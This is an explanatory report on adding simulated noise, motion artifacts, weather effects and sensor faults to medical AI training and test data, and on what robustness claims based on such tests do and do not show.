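# Adding artificial noise and simulated sensor faults to the training data of medical AI, and what this shows about robustness

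## What noise injection is and what a robustness claim says

Medical AI models learn from recorded data such as X-ray images, electrocardiograms (ECGs), vital signs and clinical notes. The recordings they receive in use are often worse than the training data because electrodes come loose, patients move or a monitor drops out for a few minutes. Noise injection is a way to prepare a model for this. Developers add artificial noise or simulated faults to some of the training inputs, leave the labels (the correct answers) unchanged, and train the model on the mixture. They then usually test the model on altered data too and describe it as robust if its score drops little.

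In a hypothetical paper, researchers build a model that sorts patients by urgency from images and sensor readings. They alter 15% of the training records with random noise, weather effects and simulated sensor failures, measure 94% accuracy on altered test records, and conclude that the model is robust. Weather effects would make little sense for a CT scanner, but some medical cameras are used outdoors. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* describes drones with thermal cameras that allow remote triage in inaccessible areas.

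The 94% is hard to interpret on its own. The same model might score 95% on clean data (data as originally recorded), or it might score 99%, in which case the faults multiplied its errors by six. A model trained without altered records might also reach 94%, which would mean that training on them had not helped. If 94% of the test patients are not urgent, a program that labels every patient "not urgent" would also score 94%. The reader would also need to know how strong the alterations were, how the 15% divides among three quite different kinds of fault, whether the same software altered the training and test records, where the test patients came from, and whether anyone has compared the simulated faults with real ones.

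*A Blockchain-Enabled Federated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Secure Wearable Biosensor-Based Health Monitoring* tests a trained model on sensor noise, gradual drift and missing vital signs, and finds that performance hardly changes. Corrupted clinical text, however, cut accuracy to 65.9%. According to the paper, stability under sensor faults does not establish the same robustness in real clinics, because the labels are synthetic and closely follow threshold patterns in the data. A heart rate far above a cut-off stays above it after a little noise, so a model can easily pass such a test.

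### Training, validation and test sets

Developers normally divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the validation set to choose settings such as the size of a neural network, and the test set only to assess the finished model. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) takes these definitions from Ripley's 1996 work.

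Noise injection can undermine this arrangement in two ways. If developers make noisy copies before dividing the data, a record can land in the training set and its copy in the test set, so the model is tested on a patient whose data it was trained on. Developers also have to choose the altered share (the fraction of training examples that carry a simulated fault). If they try 5%, 15% and 30% and keep whichever gives the best test score, they have used the test set as a validation set, and the score they report will likely be too high.

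The word "validation" has different meanings in different fields. In medicine it usually means confirming that a finished tool works, which machine learning researchers call testing. Walston and colleagues point to a well-known 2016 paper on diabetic eye disease whose "validation set" was a test set in machine learning terms. Regulators also use the word differently. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* prefers "tuning data" for the set between the training and test sets, because "validation" has a specific meaning in US device regulation. The EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines "validation data" as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning it.

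A test set drawn from the same pool as the training data has much the same patients, machines and recording habits. Models often do worse on data from elsewhere because of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. They may also have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to it. External validation ("validation" in the medical sense) can expose both problems. Walston and colleagues also count data from a later period as external, but a later year at the same hospital may share that hospital's equipment and routines. Stricter external validation requires test data from institutions that supplied no training data.

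### Altering inputs to train and altering inputs to test

Noise injection is a form of data augmentation, in which developers transform existing training examples to get more varied ones. Some augmentation flips an image or changes its contrast, while noise injection imitates degradation. For example, Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, trained a classifier to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on chest X-rays and added four common types of imaging noise, hoping the model would cope better with images from other hospitals. They did this partly because privacy law makes large, diverse medical datasets hard to collect.

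The share of the training data that was altered and the severity of the alteration describe most of what the developers did. Researchers often express severity as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise, in decibels. *Homeostasis-Inspired, Quality-Adaptive Preprocessing for Multi-Label ECG Diagnosis* is unusually explicit about both. Its training set included one corrupted copy of every original record, so half of the set was altered. Each copy had either a slow wandering of the baseline or noise resembling muscle activity, with the muscle noise added at a random SNR between 0 and 35 decibels. At 0 decibels the noise is as powerful as the heartbeat signal, and at 35 it has about one three-thousandth of the power.

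That experiment is a borderline case of noise injection, which ordinarily leaves labels unchanged. A diagnosis remains true of the patient when the recording gets noisy. But this model judged recording quality, which noise can change, so the worst copies were relabelled as artifacts.

Altering the training data is meant to change the model, whereas altering the test data measures the model's performance without changing it. Papers blur the two, probably because the same software can do both. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures performance on a benchmark of seven image corruptions, each at five levels of severity. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) describes an entry in a challenge on motion-sensor data. It first reports that a model trained on clean data lost almost 4 percentage points of macro-F1 (an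 accuracy score that weights all classes equally) when the organisers' artificial faults were present. It then adds random jitter, rescaling, small rotations and dropped channels to training to close the gap.

Two ways of training and two ways of testing give four scores. The hypothetical paper reports one of them.

Noise injection also differs from label noise and adversarial attacks. Label noise means errors or uncertainty in the answers, as when two radiologists disagree about a scan, and corrupting the inputs does not correct it. An adversarial attack is a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, designed to make the model fail. Resistance to ordinary noise does not guarantee resistance to attacks. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes earlier findings that a method called RobustAugMix kept its robustness to common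 noise and its performance on clean data but lost accuracy under attack.

### Robustness as a relation

To call a model robust without saying to what is to leave the sentence unfinished. A 2023 account in the philosophy of machine learning supplies the missing parts. The robustness target is whatever should stay stable, usually a performance measure. The robustness modifier is whatever changes, which for noise injection is the input data. The account adds a domain, the range of changes under consideration, and a tolerance, the largest movement in the target that the user will accept. For a performance score, write *T* for the score on clean data, *T(m)* for the score under change *m*, *D* for the domain and *α* for the tolerance. The model is robust if

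|*T* − *T(m)*| ≤ *α* for every *m* in *D*.

A model is robust if a given performance measure stays within a given margin under every change in a specified set. A model whose score collapses under one of ten kinds of fault does not meet this definition, even if its average over all ten is good. The definition compares a model's performance under these changes only with its own performance without them, so a poor model that stays equally poor under noise counts as robust. Robustness is therefore worth claiming only for a model that performs well to begin with.

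Whether a model counts as robust depends heavily on the domain and the margin. *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026) tested a model that predicts deaths from hospital records, adding Gaussian noise, random values that follow a bell curve, at 0, 0.1 and 0.3 times the spread of the signal. The two nonzero levels correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of about 20 and 10.5 decibels. The model's AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, fell from 0.923 without noise to 0.893 at the weaker level and 0.825 at the stronger. With a margin of 0.05, the model is robust to the weaker noise but not to the stronger.

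The same results show how easily a high score can be mistaken for a stable one. The paper claims that its model is more robust than MUSE, the method it builds on, and that the model's lead widens under heavy noise. But the lead was 0.024 at the moderate noise level and 0.023 at the high one. The new model scored higher at both levels but was no more stable between them, as both models lost almost the same amount, about 0.07.

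Robustness also depends on which model and task are tested. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applies 40 kinds of perturbation across eight types of medical data. For models trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, performance at locating a described object in an image fell by more than 60%. For models writing captions with no task-specific training, it fell by less than 7%. The models differed in training as well as task, so the task alone may not explain the gap, but a single claim of robustness could not describe both results.

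Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, ask developers to name the mechanism that degrades the data and the performance measure to protect, and to collect the priority cases for a task in a "robustness specification". Their example specification, for a system that drafts MRI reports, includes scanners from the top four vendors and common imaging artifacts, and allows the system to refuse very low-quality images.

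### Eight concepts of robustness in healthcare

Readers from different fields will interpret a robustness claim differently if it doesn't specify what the model is robust to. *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts* limits robustness to slight variations or noise in the input, and treats performance at other hospitals separately as generalizability. *AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings* extends the word to different populations, complex cases and unexpected situations. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) focuses on whether a model picks up traces of the laboratory and the scanner. A developer who has tested a model only for sensor noise can call it robust in good faith, and a physician can take this to mean that it handles unusual patients.

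The most systematic review of these meanings is *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the notions of robustness found in 274 records into eight concepts. The review did not assess methods for improving robustness, so the last column below is this report's judgement, based on the definition of noise injection.

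| Concept | What varies | Does noise injection address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | The input degrades during acquisition, measurement or processing | Yes, for the kinds of fault simulated |
| Missing data | Part of the input is unavailable | Partly, if the simulated faults include gaps or dead sensors |
| Label noise | The training labels are uncertain or wrong | No |
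| Imbalanced data | Some classes have far fewer examples than others | No |
| Feature extraction and selection | The features depend on the data subset or the recording conditions | Not directly |
| Model specification and learning | Settings and training procedure differ | No |
| External data and domain shift | Patients, care settings, equipment or protocols differ | Only where the difference resembles a simulated fault |
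| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters the input to change the prediction | No |

Input perturbations were the most common of the eight concepts, accounting for 142 of 526 combinations of specialty, data type, model type and concept (27%). That share may partly reflect the search, which relied mostly on the terms "robust", "noise" and "perturbation". Still, noise injection directly addresses only one of the eight concepts and relates to two more.

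### What a claim can rest on

Six kinds of evidence can support a robustness claim. A clean test measures performance on unaltered data, which provides the baseline for the other results. A matched test uses data altered by the same kind of procedure as the training set, and shows whether the model has learned to handle those particular alterations. An unseen-fault test uses kinds of fault that were absent from training, and shows whether the benefit extends to them. A test on real faults uses recordings that degraded while they were being made. Testing at other sites, or external validation, adds differences in patients, equipment and practice. Evidence from clinical use comes from running the model in actual care, where staff have to obtain the inputs and act on the outputs.

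The hypothetical 94% comes from a matched test if the researchers altered the training and test sets in the same way, but they have not said whether they did. Real faults need not be hard to collect. *In Shift and In Variance* uses recordings from 16 people who first put on motion sensors without guidance and later wore them as researchers had placed them. Without guidance, some sensors could end up upside down, an error of 180 degrees, while the random rotations in the motion-sensor challenge went no higher than 15 degrees.

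Stronger evidence is still uncommon. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and found no robustness assessment for 31.4%. The most common evidence, reported for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets. The researchers consider this a convenient proxy rather than a rigorous guarantee, because the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown. Tests on data from external sites appeared for 9.8%, on shifted data for 5.9% and on synthetic data for 3.9%.

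## Simulating noise, poor images and weather

Choosing a noise model should start with what physically happens to the patient, sensor or scanner to cause the fault. This step is easy to skip. *CaReS-BiNet*, a 2026 model that classifies heartbeats, adds independent Gaussian noise to every sample of an ECG, and the paper says this simulates sensor noise, motion artifacts and differences in recording. Gaussian noise imitates the faint hiss of an amplifier fairly well, but a patient who rolls over in bed produces a large swing in the signal that may last a second or two and can look like a heartbeat.

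To simulate a disturbance, it helps to know how it combines with the signal, which frequencies it occupies, and when it starts and stops. Mains hum adds to an ECG signal, sits at 50 or 60 Hz and often lasts for the whole recording, so a sine wave describes it well. Photon noise in an X-ray depends on how many photons arrive, so its strength differs between parts of the image. When a patient's head moves during an MRI scan, the scanner still measures correctly but the head is in a different place, so the movement does not add noise as hum and photon noise do.

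Developers also have to decide where in the processing chain to add the fault. *TRACE* (2026), which describes an ECG model, adds a 0.2 Hz drift to test recordings after preprocessing. That preprocessing includes a filter that removes everything below 0.5 Hz, so the drift would have largely disappeared if it had been added before the filter. The paper states that the test measures the model with the filter bypassed, so it is not a test of the whole system.

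### Noise in images

Mai and Hall's chest X-ray experiment used four types of noise: Gaussian, Poisson, speckle and salt-and-pepper. In the table, *x* is a pixel's original brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, *y* is its altered brightness, and *n* is a Gaussian random value with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The settings are reasonable starting points, but no standard prescribes them.

| Noise | Formula | Typical setting | Resembles | Does not resemble |
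|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | *y* = *x* + *n* | σ from 0.01 to 0.1 | Electronic noise in a detector | The streaks and coarse grain of a low-dose CT scan |
| Poisson | *y* = *k*/*N*, where *k* is a random count with mean *Nx* | *N* from 100 to 10,000 photons at full brightness | Photon counting in X-ray detectors and dim cameras | Noise in MRI or ultrasound |
| Speckle | *y* = *x*(1 + *n*) | σ from 0.05 to 0.3 | Interfering echoes in ultrasound | Noise in an X-ray |
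| Salt-and-pepper | *y* = 0 or 1, each with probability *p*/2; otherwise *y* = *x* | *p* from 0.01 to 0.05 | Faulty pixels, corrupted transmission | Ordinary noise in almost any scanner |

The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons on average therefore varies by about 1%, and one that receives 100 varies by about 10%. Cutting the X-ray dose to a quarter doubles the relative noise.

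An X-ray machine's software has usually taken the logarithm of the photon counts, inverted the result and sharpened it, so the pixel values in the finished image are no longer counts. If developers add Poisson noise to the finished image, a completely black pixel gets none, although black areas are where the detector received the most photons and some noise remains. A more faithful simulation estimates the original counts, adds noise to them and repeats the processing. This matters even more in CT, because reconstruction turns noise in the raw measurements into streaks and grain that spread across neighbouring pixels.

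MRI noise is close to Gaussian in the raw measurements. The usual MRI image shows only their magnitude, which cannot fall below zero, so noise in dark areas follows a lopsided (Rician) distribution. Adding Gaussian noise to the finished image therefore approximates real noise well in bright tissue but poorly in the background.

Real speckle comes from interference between echoes from structures too small for the ultrasound scanner to separate. Its grains are about as large as the finest detail the scanner can resolve, whereas the formula alters every pixel independently. Where speckle is fully developed, its standard deviation is about 52% of the average echo amplitude, well above the formula's usual settings. Scanners compress the brightness logarithmically for display, which makes the noise roughly additive, so the multiplicative formula belongs before that step.

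*BenchECG and xECG* (2025) applies the speckle formula to ECGs on the grounds that sensor noise often grows with the signal. The formula adds almost no noise to the nearly flat stretches between heartbeats, where muscle noise and mains hum are easiest to see.

Salt-and-pepper noise is the hardest of the four to justify. It resembles dead pixels in a detector, but those stay in the same place from one image to the next, and calibration software normally fills them in. Training on random black and white dots might still improve a model, but that would be little evidence that the model can handle faults a hospital is likely to meet.

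### Patient motion in MRI

Motion is a common cause of poor MRI scans. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (Safari, Eidex and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 15–20% of brain and nerve imaging exams need repeat scans, which may cost more than $300,000 a year per scanner.

An MRI scanner fills in a grid called k-space, often line by line over several minutes, and a mathematical operation called the Fourier transform converts the full grid into an image. The centre of the grid holds the broad areas of light and dark, and the outer lines hold fine detail. If the patient's head moves partway through, the scanner records some lines with the head in one position and some with it in another, but the transform combines them as if the head had stayed still.

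Spieker, Eichhorn and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Retrospective Motion Correction in MRI*, describe how developers reproduce this from a motion-free scan:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the motion-free image to get its k-space.
2. Choose when the head moves and where it goes. A rigid movement needs six numbers, three for rotation and three for translation.
3. Rotate and shift the image accordingly, and take the Fourier transform of the moved image.
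4. Replace the k-space lines that the scanner would have recorded after the movement with the same lines from the moved image.
5. Transform the mixed k-space back into an image.

The corrupted k-space is *y* = Σ *M*ₜ*FU*ₜ*x*, summed over the moments *t* of the scan. Here *x* is the motion-free image, *U*ₜ moves it to its position at moment *t*, *F* is the Fourier transform, and *M*ₜ keeps only the lines the scanner records at that moment.

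Suppose a scan has 256 lines, recorded from top to bottom, and the patient's head turns by three degrees after line 180. Lines 181 to 256 then come from the turned head. The central lines, around 128, do not change, so the image keeps its overall contrast but gains blurring and ringing near edges. The same turn after line 120 would do much more damage. Many scans record the lines in another order, and Spieker and colleagues stress that the timing of the simulated motion must match how the scanner acquires data.

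Translations can be simulated directly in k-space, because shifting an image is equivalent to multiplying each point of its k-space by exp(−*i*2π*ak*), where *a* is the size of the shift and *k* the position in k-space along the direction of the shift. Safari and colleagues describe a version that alters randomly chosen lines and leaves the centre unchanged, which suits scans that record the centre first. It also means that the simulated patient never moves during the most sensitive part of the scan, although a real patient can.

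The usual rigid-body model treats the head as a solid object in an otherwise unchanged scanner. It omits the slight deformation of the brain with each heartbeat and the changes that movement causes in the magnetic field. It also omits spin-history effects, in which tissue that moves receives a different sequence of radio pulses and so gives off a stronger or weaker signal. Developers who work from a single two-dimensional slice also cannot simulate movement out of that slice. Developers can add some of these effects to the simulation if they have the data.

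The rigid model is inadequate for the heart and abdomen because organs change shape with every breath and heartbeat. Developers can instead warp the image with a map of displacements, ideally one measured by comparing real scans of the organ in different positions. A simpler method shifts the whole image back and forth following a sine wave, which Spieker and colleagues call a strongly simplified representation.

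### Noise in ECGs

ECG electrodes pick up voltages of around a millivolt, so interference easily reaches a similar size. *A Generative Adversarial Approach To ECG Synthesis And Denoising* (2020) attributes power-line interference, which comes from the mains supply, to differences in skin contact between electrodes and to stray currents through the patient and the cables. Developers usually imitate it with a sine wave at 50 Hz, or 60 Hz in North America. *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion* (2026) adds two harmonics (multiples of the basic frequency).

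Baseline wander is a slow rise and fall of the whole trace, caused mainly by breathing and body movement. The same atrial fibrillation paper simulates it with a sine wave at 0.1 Hz, or six breaths a minute. *TRACE* uses 0.2 Hz, or twelve breaths a minute, which is closer to the breathing rate of an adult at rest. *BenchECG and xECG* instead separates out everything below 0.5 Hz in each recording, shuffles these real baselines, and adds them to other patients' heartbeats.

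Muscle noise is faster and more irregular, and researchers often simulate it with Gaussian noise restricted to 20–500 Hz. The sampling rate limits how much of this range the training data can include. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026) uses recordings with 125 samples a second, which can represent frequencies only up to 62.5 Hz. Most of the muscle noise range and all the harmonics of mains hum lie above that.

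A masked interval replaces a stretch of the signal with zeros or another constant to imitate a brief loss of contact. Saturation, a related fault, occurs when the voltage exceeds the amplifier's range. *Delineation of the electrocardiogram with a mixed-quality-annotations dataset using convolutional neural networks* imitates it by clipping the signal at a chosen fraction of the recording's peak. Losing an entire lead is a separate fault, called a missing channel.

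### Setting the severity

Once developers have chosen a type of noise, they can scale it to a target signal-to-noise ratio with

noise power = signal power / 10^(SNR/10).

If an ECG has a strength of 0.5 mV RMS (root mean square, the square root of the average squared voltage) and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 6 decibels, the noise should have about a quarter of the signal's power, because 10^0.6 is about 4. Power is proportional to the square of voltage, so the noise needs half the signal's voltage, about 0.25 mV RMS. If the noise is a sine wave, its peak is about 0.35 mV. A developer who forgets the square root and divides the voltage by 4 will add only 0.125 mV RMS of noise. The ratio will then be about 12 decibels, and reporting it as 6 will make the test seem much harder than it was.

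The SNR also doesn't measure how noise is spread over time. If all the noise in a ten-second recording with an SNR of 6 decibels falls within one second, it reaches 0.79 mV RMS in that second and obscures the heartbeat.

In *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), the corruption is barely perceptible at 24 decibels. At 6 decibels, Gaussian noise hides the small waves before and after the main spike of each heartbeat, but the spike is still identifiable. The model's accuracy was essentially unchanged down to 12 decibels. The Gaussian noise in *TRACE* works out at about 14 decibels and its drift at 3. *CaReS-BiNet* uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If its heartbeats have a standard deviation of 1, that is 40 decibels, which would be too faint to notice on the trace.

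Ideally, developers would choose a severity based on measurements of real recordings. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) comes close. It uses 10 decibels as its reference level because earlier work had reported this as the average strength of muscle noise, but it applies the same level to baseline wander and mains hum without a similar measurement for either.

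### Recorded noise

Developers can record real noise instead of generating it. The best-known collection is PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, from 1984. Researchers put standard ECG electrodes on the limbs of physically active volunteers, in positions where the heartbeat did not show up, so the recorders captured only noise. They then assembled three half-hour recordings, one mostly of baseline wander, one of muscle noise and one of electrode motion.

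The database also contains 12 noisy ECGs, made by adding the electrode-motion noise to two clean recordings at 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 decibels. The noise begins after five minutes and then alternates with clean signal every two minutes. Because the originals are clean, the correct label for every heartbeat is known even where the noise makes the trace unreadable. *TrustFlow-ECG* points out that such labels are rarely available for real noisy recordings.

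Plain Gaussian noise has the same strength at every frequency and each sample is independent of the last, whereas recorded noise has structure. PhysioNet describes electrode motion as generally the most troublesome kind because it can mimic extra heartbeats and simple filters cannot easily remove it. One kind of noise can therefore be much more harmful than another at the same SNR. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025) tests its model with Gaussian noise because it is easy to control, and with the MIT-BIH noise recordings because they are closer to real conditions.

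In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) first filtered 2,678 ECGs to remove existing noise, which would have made the true signal-to-noise ratio lower than the stated one. For each ECG, they then picked a random stretch of noise from the recordings, scaled it to give a signal-to-noise ratio between 5 and 10 decibels, and added it.

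They then tested a model trained on the filtered ECGs. With one way of turning the signals into images, its macro-F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.77 under baseline wander and to 0.65 under electrode movement. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers scaled the combined noise and applied the same factor to each part, which may have left baseline wander weaker.

Well-designed artificial noise can prepare a model for recorded noise. Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography*, trained two models to detect a weak heart muscle from the single-lead ECGs that portable devices record. They trained only one of them with added Gaussian noise, which they filtered into four frequency bands, from 3–12 Hz for tremor up to 100–150 Hz for fast muscle activity.

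On ECGs without added noise, both models had an AUC-ROC of 0.90. The researchers then added noise from a portable ECG device, with twice as much noise as signal. The model trained with noise scored 0.87 and the other 0.72. (They give the SNR as 0.5, a plain ratio. As a ratio of power, that is about −3 decibels.)

The noise did more damage than was reflected in the AUC-ROC. With the decision threshold unchanged, the standard model's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, fell from 0.69 to 0.13 because it flagged nearly everyone. The specificity of the model trained with noise fell less, from 0.68 to 0.52, but this was still a large increase in false alarms. The device noise came from a single 30-second recording, and the heartbeats were still from hospital ECGs.

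The MIT-BIH database contains only 90 minutes of recorded noise, so developers who draw training and test noise from the same half hour may test the model on noise it was trained on. They should split the noise recordings, as well as the patients, between training and testing. Venton and colleagues note that it was almost impossible to record electrode movement without some baseline wander, so results for electrode movement partly reflect baseline wander too.

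When a model uses several sensors, the simulated data must also reproduce how their readings relate to each other. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* trains on heartbeats with electrode-motion noise added at signal-to-noise ratios of 24, 12 and 6 decibels, and pairs them with artificial accelerometer readings that grow as the ratio falls. It is reasonable to make noise and movement rise together, but a real patient can wave an arm without disturbing an electrode on the chest. Because the artificial readings indicate the ECG's noise level exactly, the model may learn to rely too heavily on the accelerometer.

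### Six noise types and twelve lead reversals

In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) combined many of these methods in one test. Their software, AiTiALVSD, uses a 12-lead ECG to detect whether the heart's main pumping chamber ejects 40% or less of its blood with each beat. They tested it on 681 patients from one South Korean hospital, 98 of whom had the condition.

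The six types of artificial noise were mains hum, muscle noise, baseline wander, a sudden baseline shift, white noise on part of the signal, and masked intervals. The AUC-ROC was 0.971 without added noise and ranged from 0.950 to 0.975 with it. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model detected, was 89.8% without added noise and ranged from 81.2% to 92.1% with it.

Muscle noise reduced specificity the most, from 0.940 to 0.847. Among the 583 patients without the condition, false alarms rose from about 35 to about 89. The chance that a positive result was correct fell from 71.5% to 50.8%. As in the study by Khunte and colleagues, the model could still rank patients well, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold. A clinic using that threshold would notice the extra false alarms, but they would not show up in a paper that reported only the AUC-ROC.

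The researchers also simulated electrodes on the wrong limbs. Four limb electrodes can be arranged in 24 ways, but swapping the two on the legs makes almost no difference, which leaves 12 distinct patterns, including the correct one. The AUC-ROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.971 and stayed above 0.9 for all but one pattern, while sensitivity ranged from 80.6% to 92.9%. These simulations are unusually trustworthy because the effect of a swap can be calculated with simple arithmetic. For example, exchanging the two arm electrodes inverts lead I and swaps leads II and III.

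The noise test is harder to interpret because a quality check had removed seven ECGs before the study began, so artificial noise was added to data that lacked some of the worst real recordings. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model is resilient, but they accept that muscle noise is a weakness and suggest adding it to the training data.

### Weather, darkness and light

Weather matters to medical AI mainly when a camera works outdoors. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) combines drone video with chest-worn sensors to help medics assess casualties on a battlefield. Fog or dust could degrade the video, but the sensors would have different problems. Sweat and rain can change an electrode's contact with the skin, cold reduces blood flow near the surface, and sunlight can leak into an optical pulse sensor. Simulated electrode noise is therefore more useful than visual effects such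 as fog to a developer working with an outdoor ECG patch.

The usual way to simulate fog in an image comes from general computer vision:

*y* = *xt* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*).

Here *x* is the clear pixel, *A* is the brightness of the fog, *d* is the distance to the object and *β* is the density of the fog. At *β* = 0.03 per metre, visibility is roughly 100 metres. A robot 5 metres from a casualty receives 86% of the original light, while a drone 50 metres up receives 22%. Adding an even grey layer over the whole picture treats everything as equally distant, which is acceptable for a drone looking straight down but wrong for a robot looking across a field.

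Developers can simulate dust with the same formula, using a brown tint and a density that varies across the image. For rain, they draw bright streaks and add a light haze, or blur small patches to imitate drops on the lens. In video, the drops and dust clouds have to persist from frame to frame.

A camera collects fewer photons in the dark, which makes the image noisier as well as darker. Multiplying every pixel by 0.1 simulates this poorly because it only darkens the image, and multiplying by 10 largely restores it. A better simulation lowers the photon count, draws Poisson noise, adds the camera's electronic noise, and only then brightens the image. With a tenth of the light, photon noise is about three times as large relative to the signal. Cameras also compensate with longer exposures, which blur anything that moves.

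Lighting matters especially for cameras that measure heart rate, because they rely on tiny changes in skin colour with each pulse, and a passing shadow can cause a much larger change.

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these problems in robots built for a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. One camera-based method often failed when the robot had no clear view of skin. Another, a neural network, usually gave a heart rate of 72–78 beats per minute whatever the true rate was. Such a network would appear robust in a test with simulated fog because its answer would hardly change. When the competition moved to night-time, the team switched to radar. They also measured breathing with a thermal camera, which works poorly when the air is close to body temperature,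 a problem that simulated fog would not reproduce.

*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) reports another competition team's tests of robots in real fog and dust. Volunteers and mannequins played the 20 casualties, some of them partly hidden under debris. The vision algorithms alone produced an answer for only 31% of the required assessments. Adding simulated fog to images of fully visible patients would not prepare a model for patients partly hidden by debris.

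The scores are broken down by casualty and by vital sign, so they do not show how much the fog reduced performance. A related paper, *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), says the field tests highlighted the need to test robustness in smoke, dust and debris. Neither set of field results measures the effect of real fog, so developers cannot use them to check the effect of simulated fog. Until someone makes that comparison for a given model, its developers can claim robustness only to simulated weather.

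In its separate data competition, DARPA gave teams raw sensor data with real noise and dropouts from clinical care, then injected artificial noise, abnormal values and sensor failures of the kind it expected on a battlefield or in an ambulance.

### Simulating a hospital bedside

Hospital surroundings can be just as difficult for a camera. Ben Salah, Jouvet and Noumeir (2026), in *Non-Contact Physiological Monitoring in Pediatric Intensive Care Units via Adaptive Masking*, wanted to measure children's heart rates from video, but tubes, masks and blankets often covered their faces. The researchers built a simulator that draws seven kinds of obstruction over clean videos:

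| Obstruction | How the simulator draws it |
|---|---|
| Medical tubes | Curved lines 3 to 8 pixels thick |
| Oxygen masks | Ellipses covering 70% of the width of the face |
| Medical tape | Rotated rectangles of 10–25 by 15–40 pixels |
| Hands | Irregular ellipses that enter from the edge of the frame |
| Shadows | Gradients with an intensity of 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Equipment | Objects blocking 15–30% of the width of the frame |
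| Blanket edges | Smooth curves |

Training becomes harder between epochs 50 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), as the probability of an obstruction rises steadily from 0 to 50% and the share of the face it covers rises from 10% to 40%. The obstructions' colours imitate real equipment, gloves and skin. Each obstruction lasts for 20–80% of a clip of about 4.3 seconds, or roughly 1 to 3.5 seconds. That is plausible for a nurse's hand but not for an oxygen mask, which would normally stay on throughout.

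On videos from the intensive care unit, the average error was 10.3 beats per minute after pretraining on clean public videos alone. Adding the stage with simulated obstructions reduced it to 6.8, and adding real hospital videos reduced it to 3.2. The simulated obstructions probably helped, but that stage also added 1,000 epochs of training, which may explain some of the improvement.

The trained model's error was 2.3 beats per minute when less than 10% of the face was covered, 3.8 when 25–70% was covered, and 7.2 when more than 70% was covered. During training, the simulator had covered at most 40% of the face.

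## Simulating failed, drifting and missing sensors

A noisy sensor still measures something, but a failed one may send nothing or keep sending believable numbers that no longer describe the patient. Developers can simulate most of these failures with a line or two of code, but deciding which readings should disappear together, and when, is harder.

### A catalogue of sensor faults

Suppose a bedside monitor records a patient's heart rate once a minute, and the rate climbs from 80 to 110 over eight minutes. In the table, *x*(*t*) is the true reading at minute *t*, *y*(*t*) is the reading the model receives, and a dash marks a missing reading.

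| Fault | Operation | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) | 80, 82, 81, 85, 92, 101, 108, 110 |
| Random dropout | Each reading goes missing independently with probability *p* | 80, –, 81, 85, 92, –, 108, 110 |
| Packet loss in bursts | Several consecutive readings go missing together | 80, 82, 81, –, –, –, –, 110 |
| Frozen value | *y*(*t*) = *x*(3) from minute 3 | 80, 82, 81, 81, 81, 81, 81, 81 |
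| Saturation | *y*(*t*) = the smaller of *x*(*t*) and 100 | 80, 82, 81, 85, 92, 100, 100, 100 |
| Drift | *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + 2(*t* − 4) from minute 4 | 80, 82, 81, 85, 94, 105, 114, 118 |
| Clock shift | *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t* − 2) | –, –, 80, 82, 81, 85, 92, 101 |
| Loss of a whole device | Every channel of the device goes missing from minute 5 | 80, 82, 81, 85, –, –, –, –, with the same gap in its other channels |

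*Cloud–Edge Collaborative Hardware Sensing with Dynamic Reliability Estimation* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives general formulas for random loss, frozen values, drift and clock shifts. The formulas are for equipment in a bank's data centres, but the same operations apply to any time series.

The frozen value is the most worrying fault in the table, because a steady 81 looks like a healthy patient. A clock shift does little harm to a model that uses one slowly changing signal, but it can cause large errors in one that compares the timing of two signals. Some models, for example, estimate blood pressure from the delay between a heartbeat on the ECG and the pulse arriving at the finger. That delay is about a fifth of a second, so a clock error of 0.05 seconds would throw the measurement off by about a quarter.

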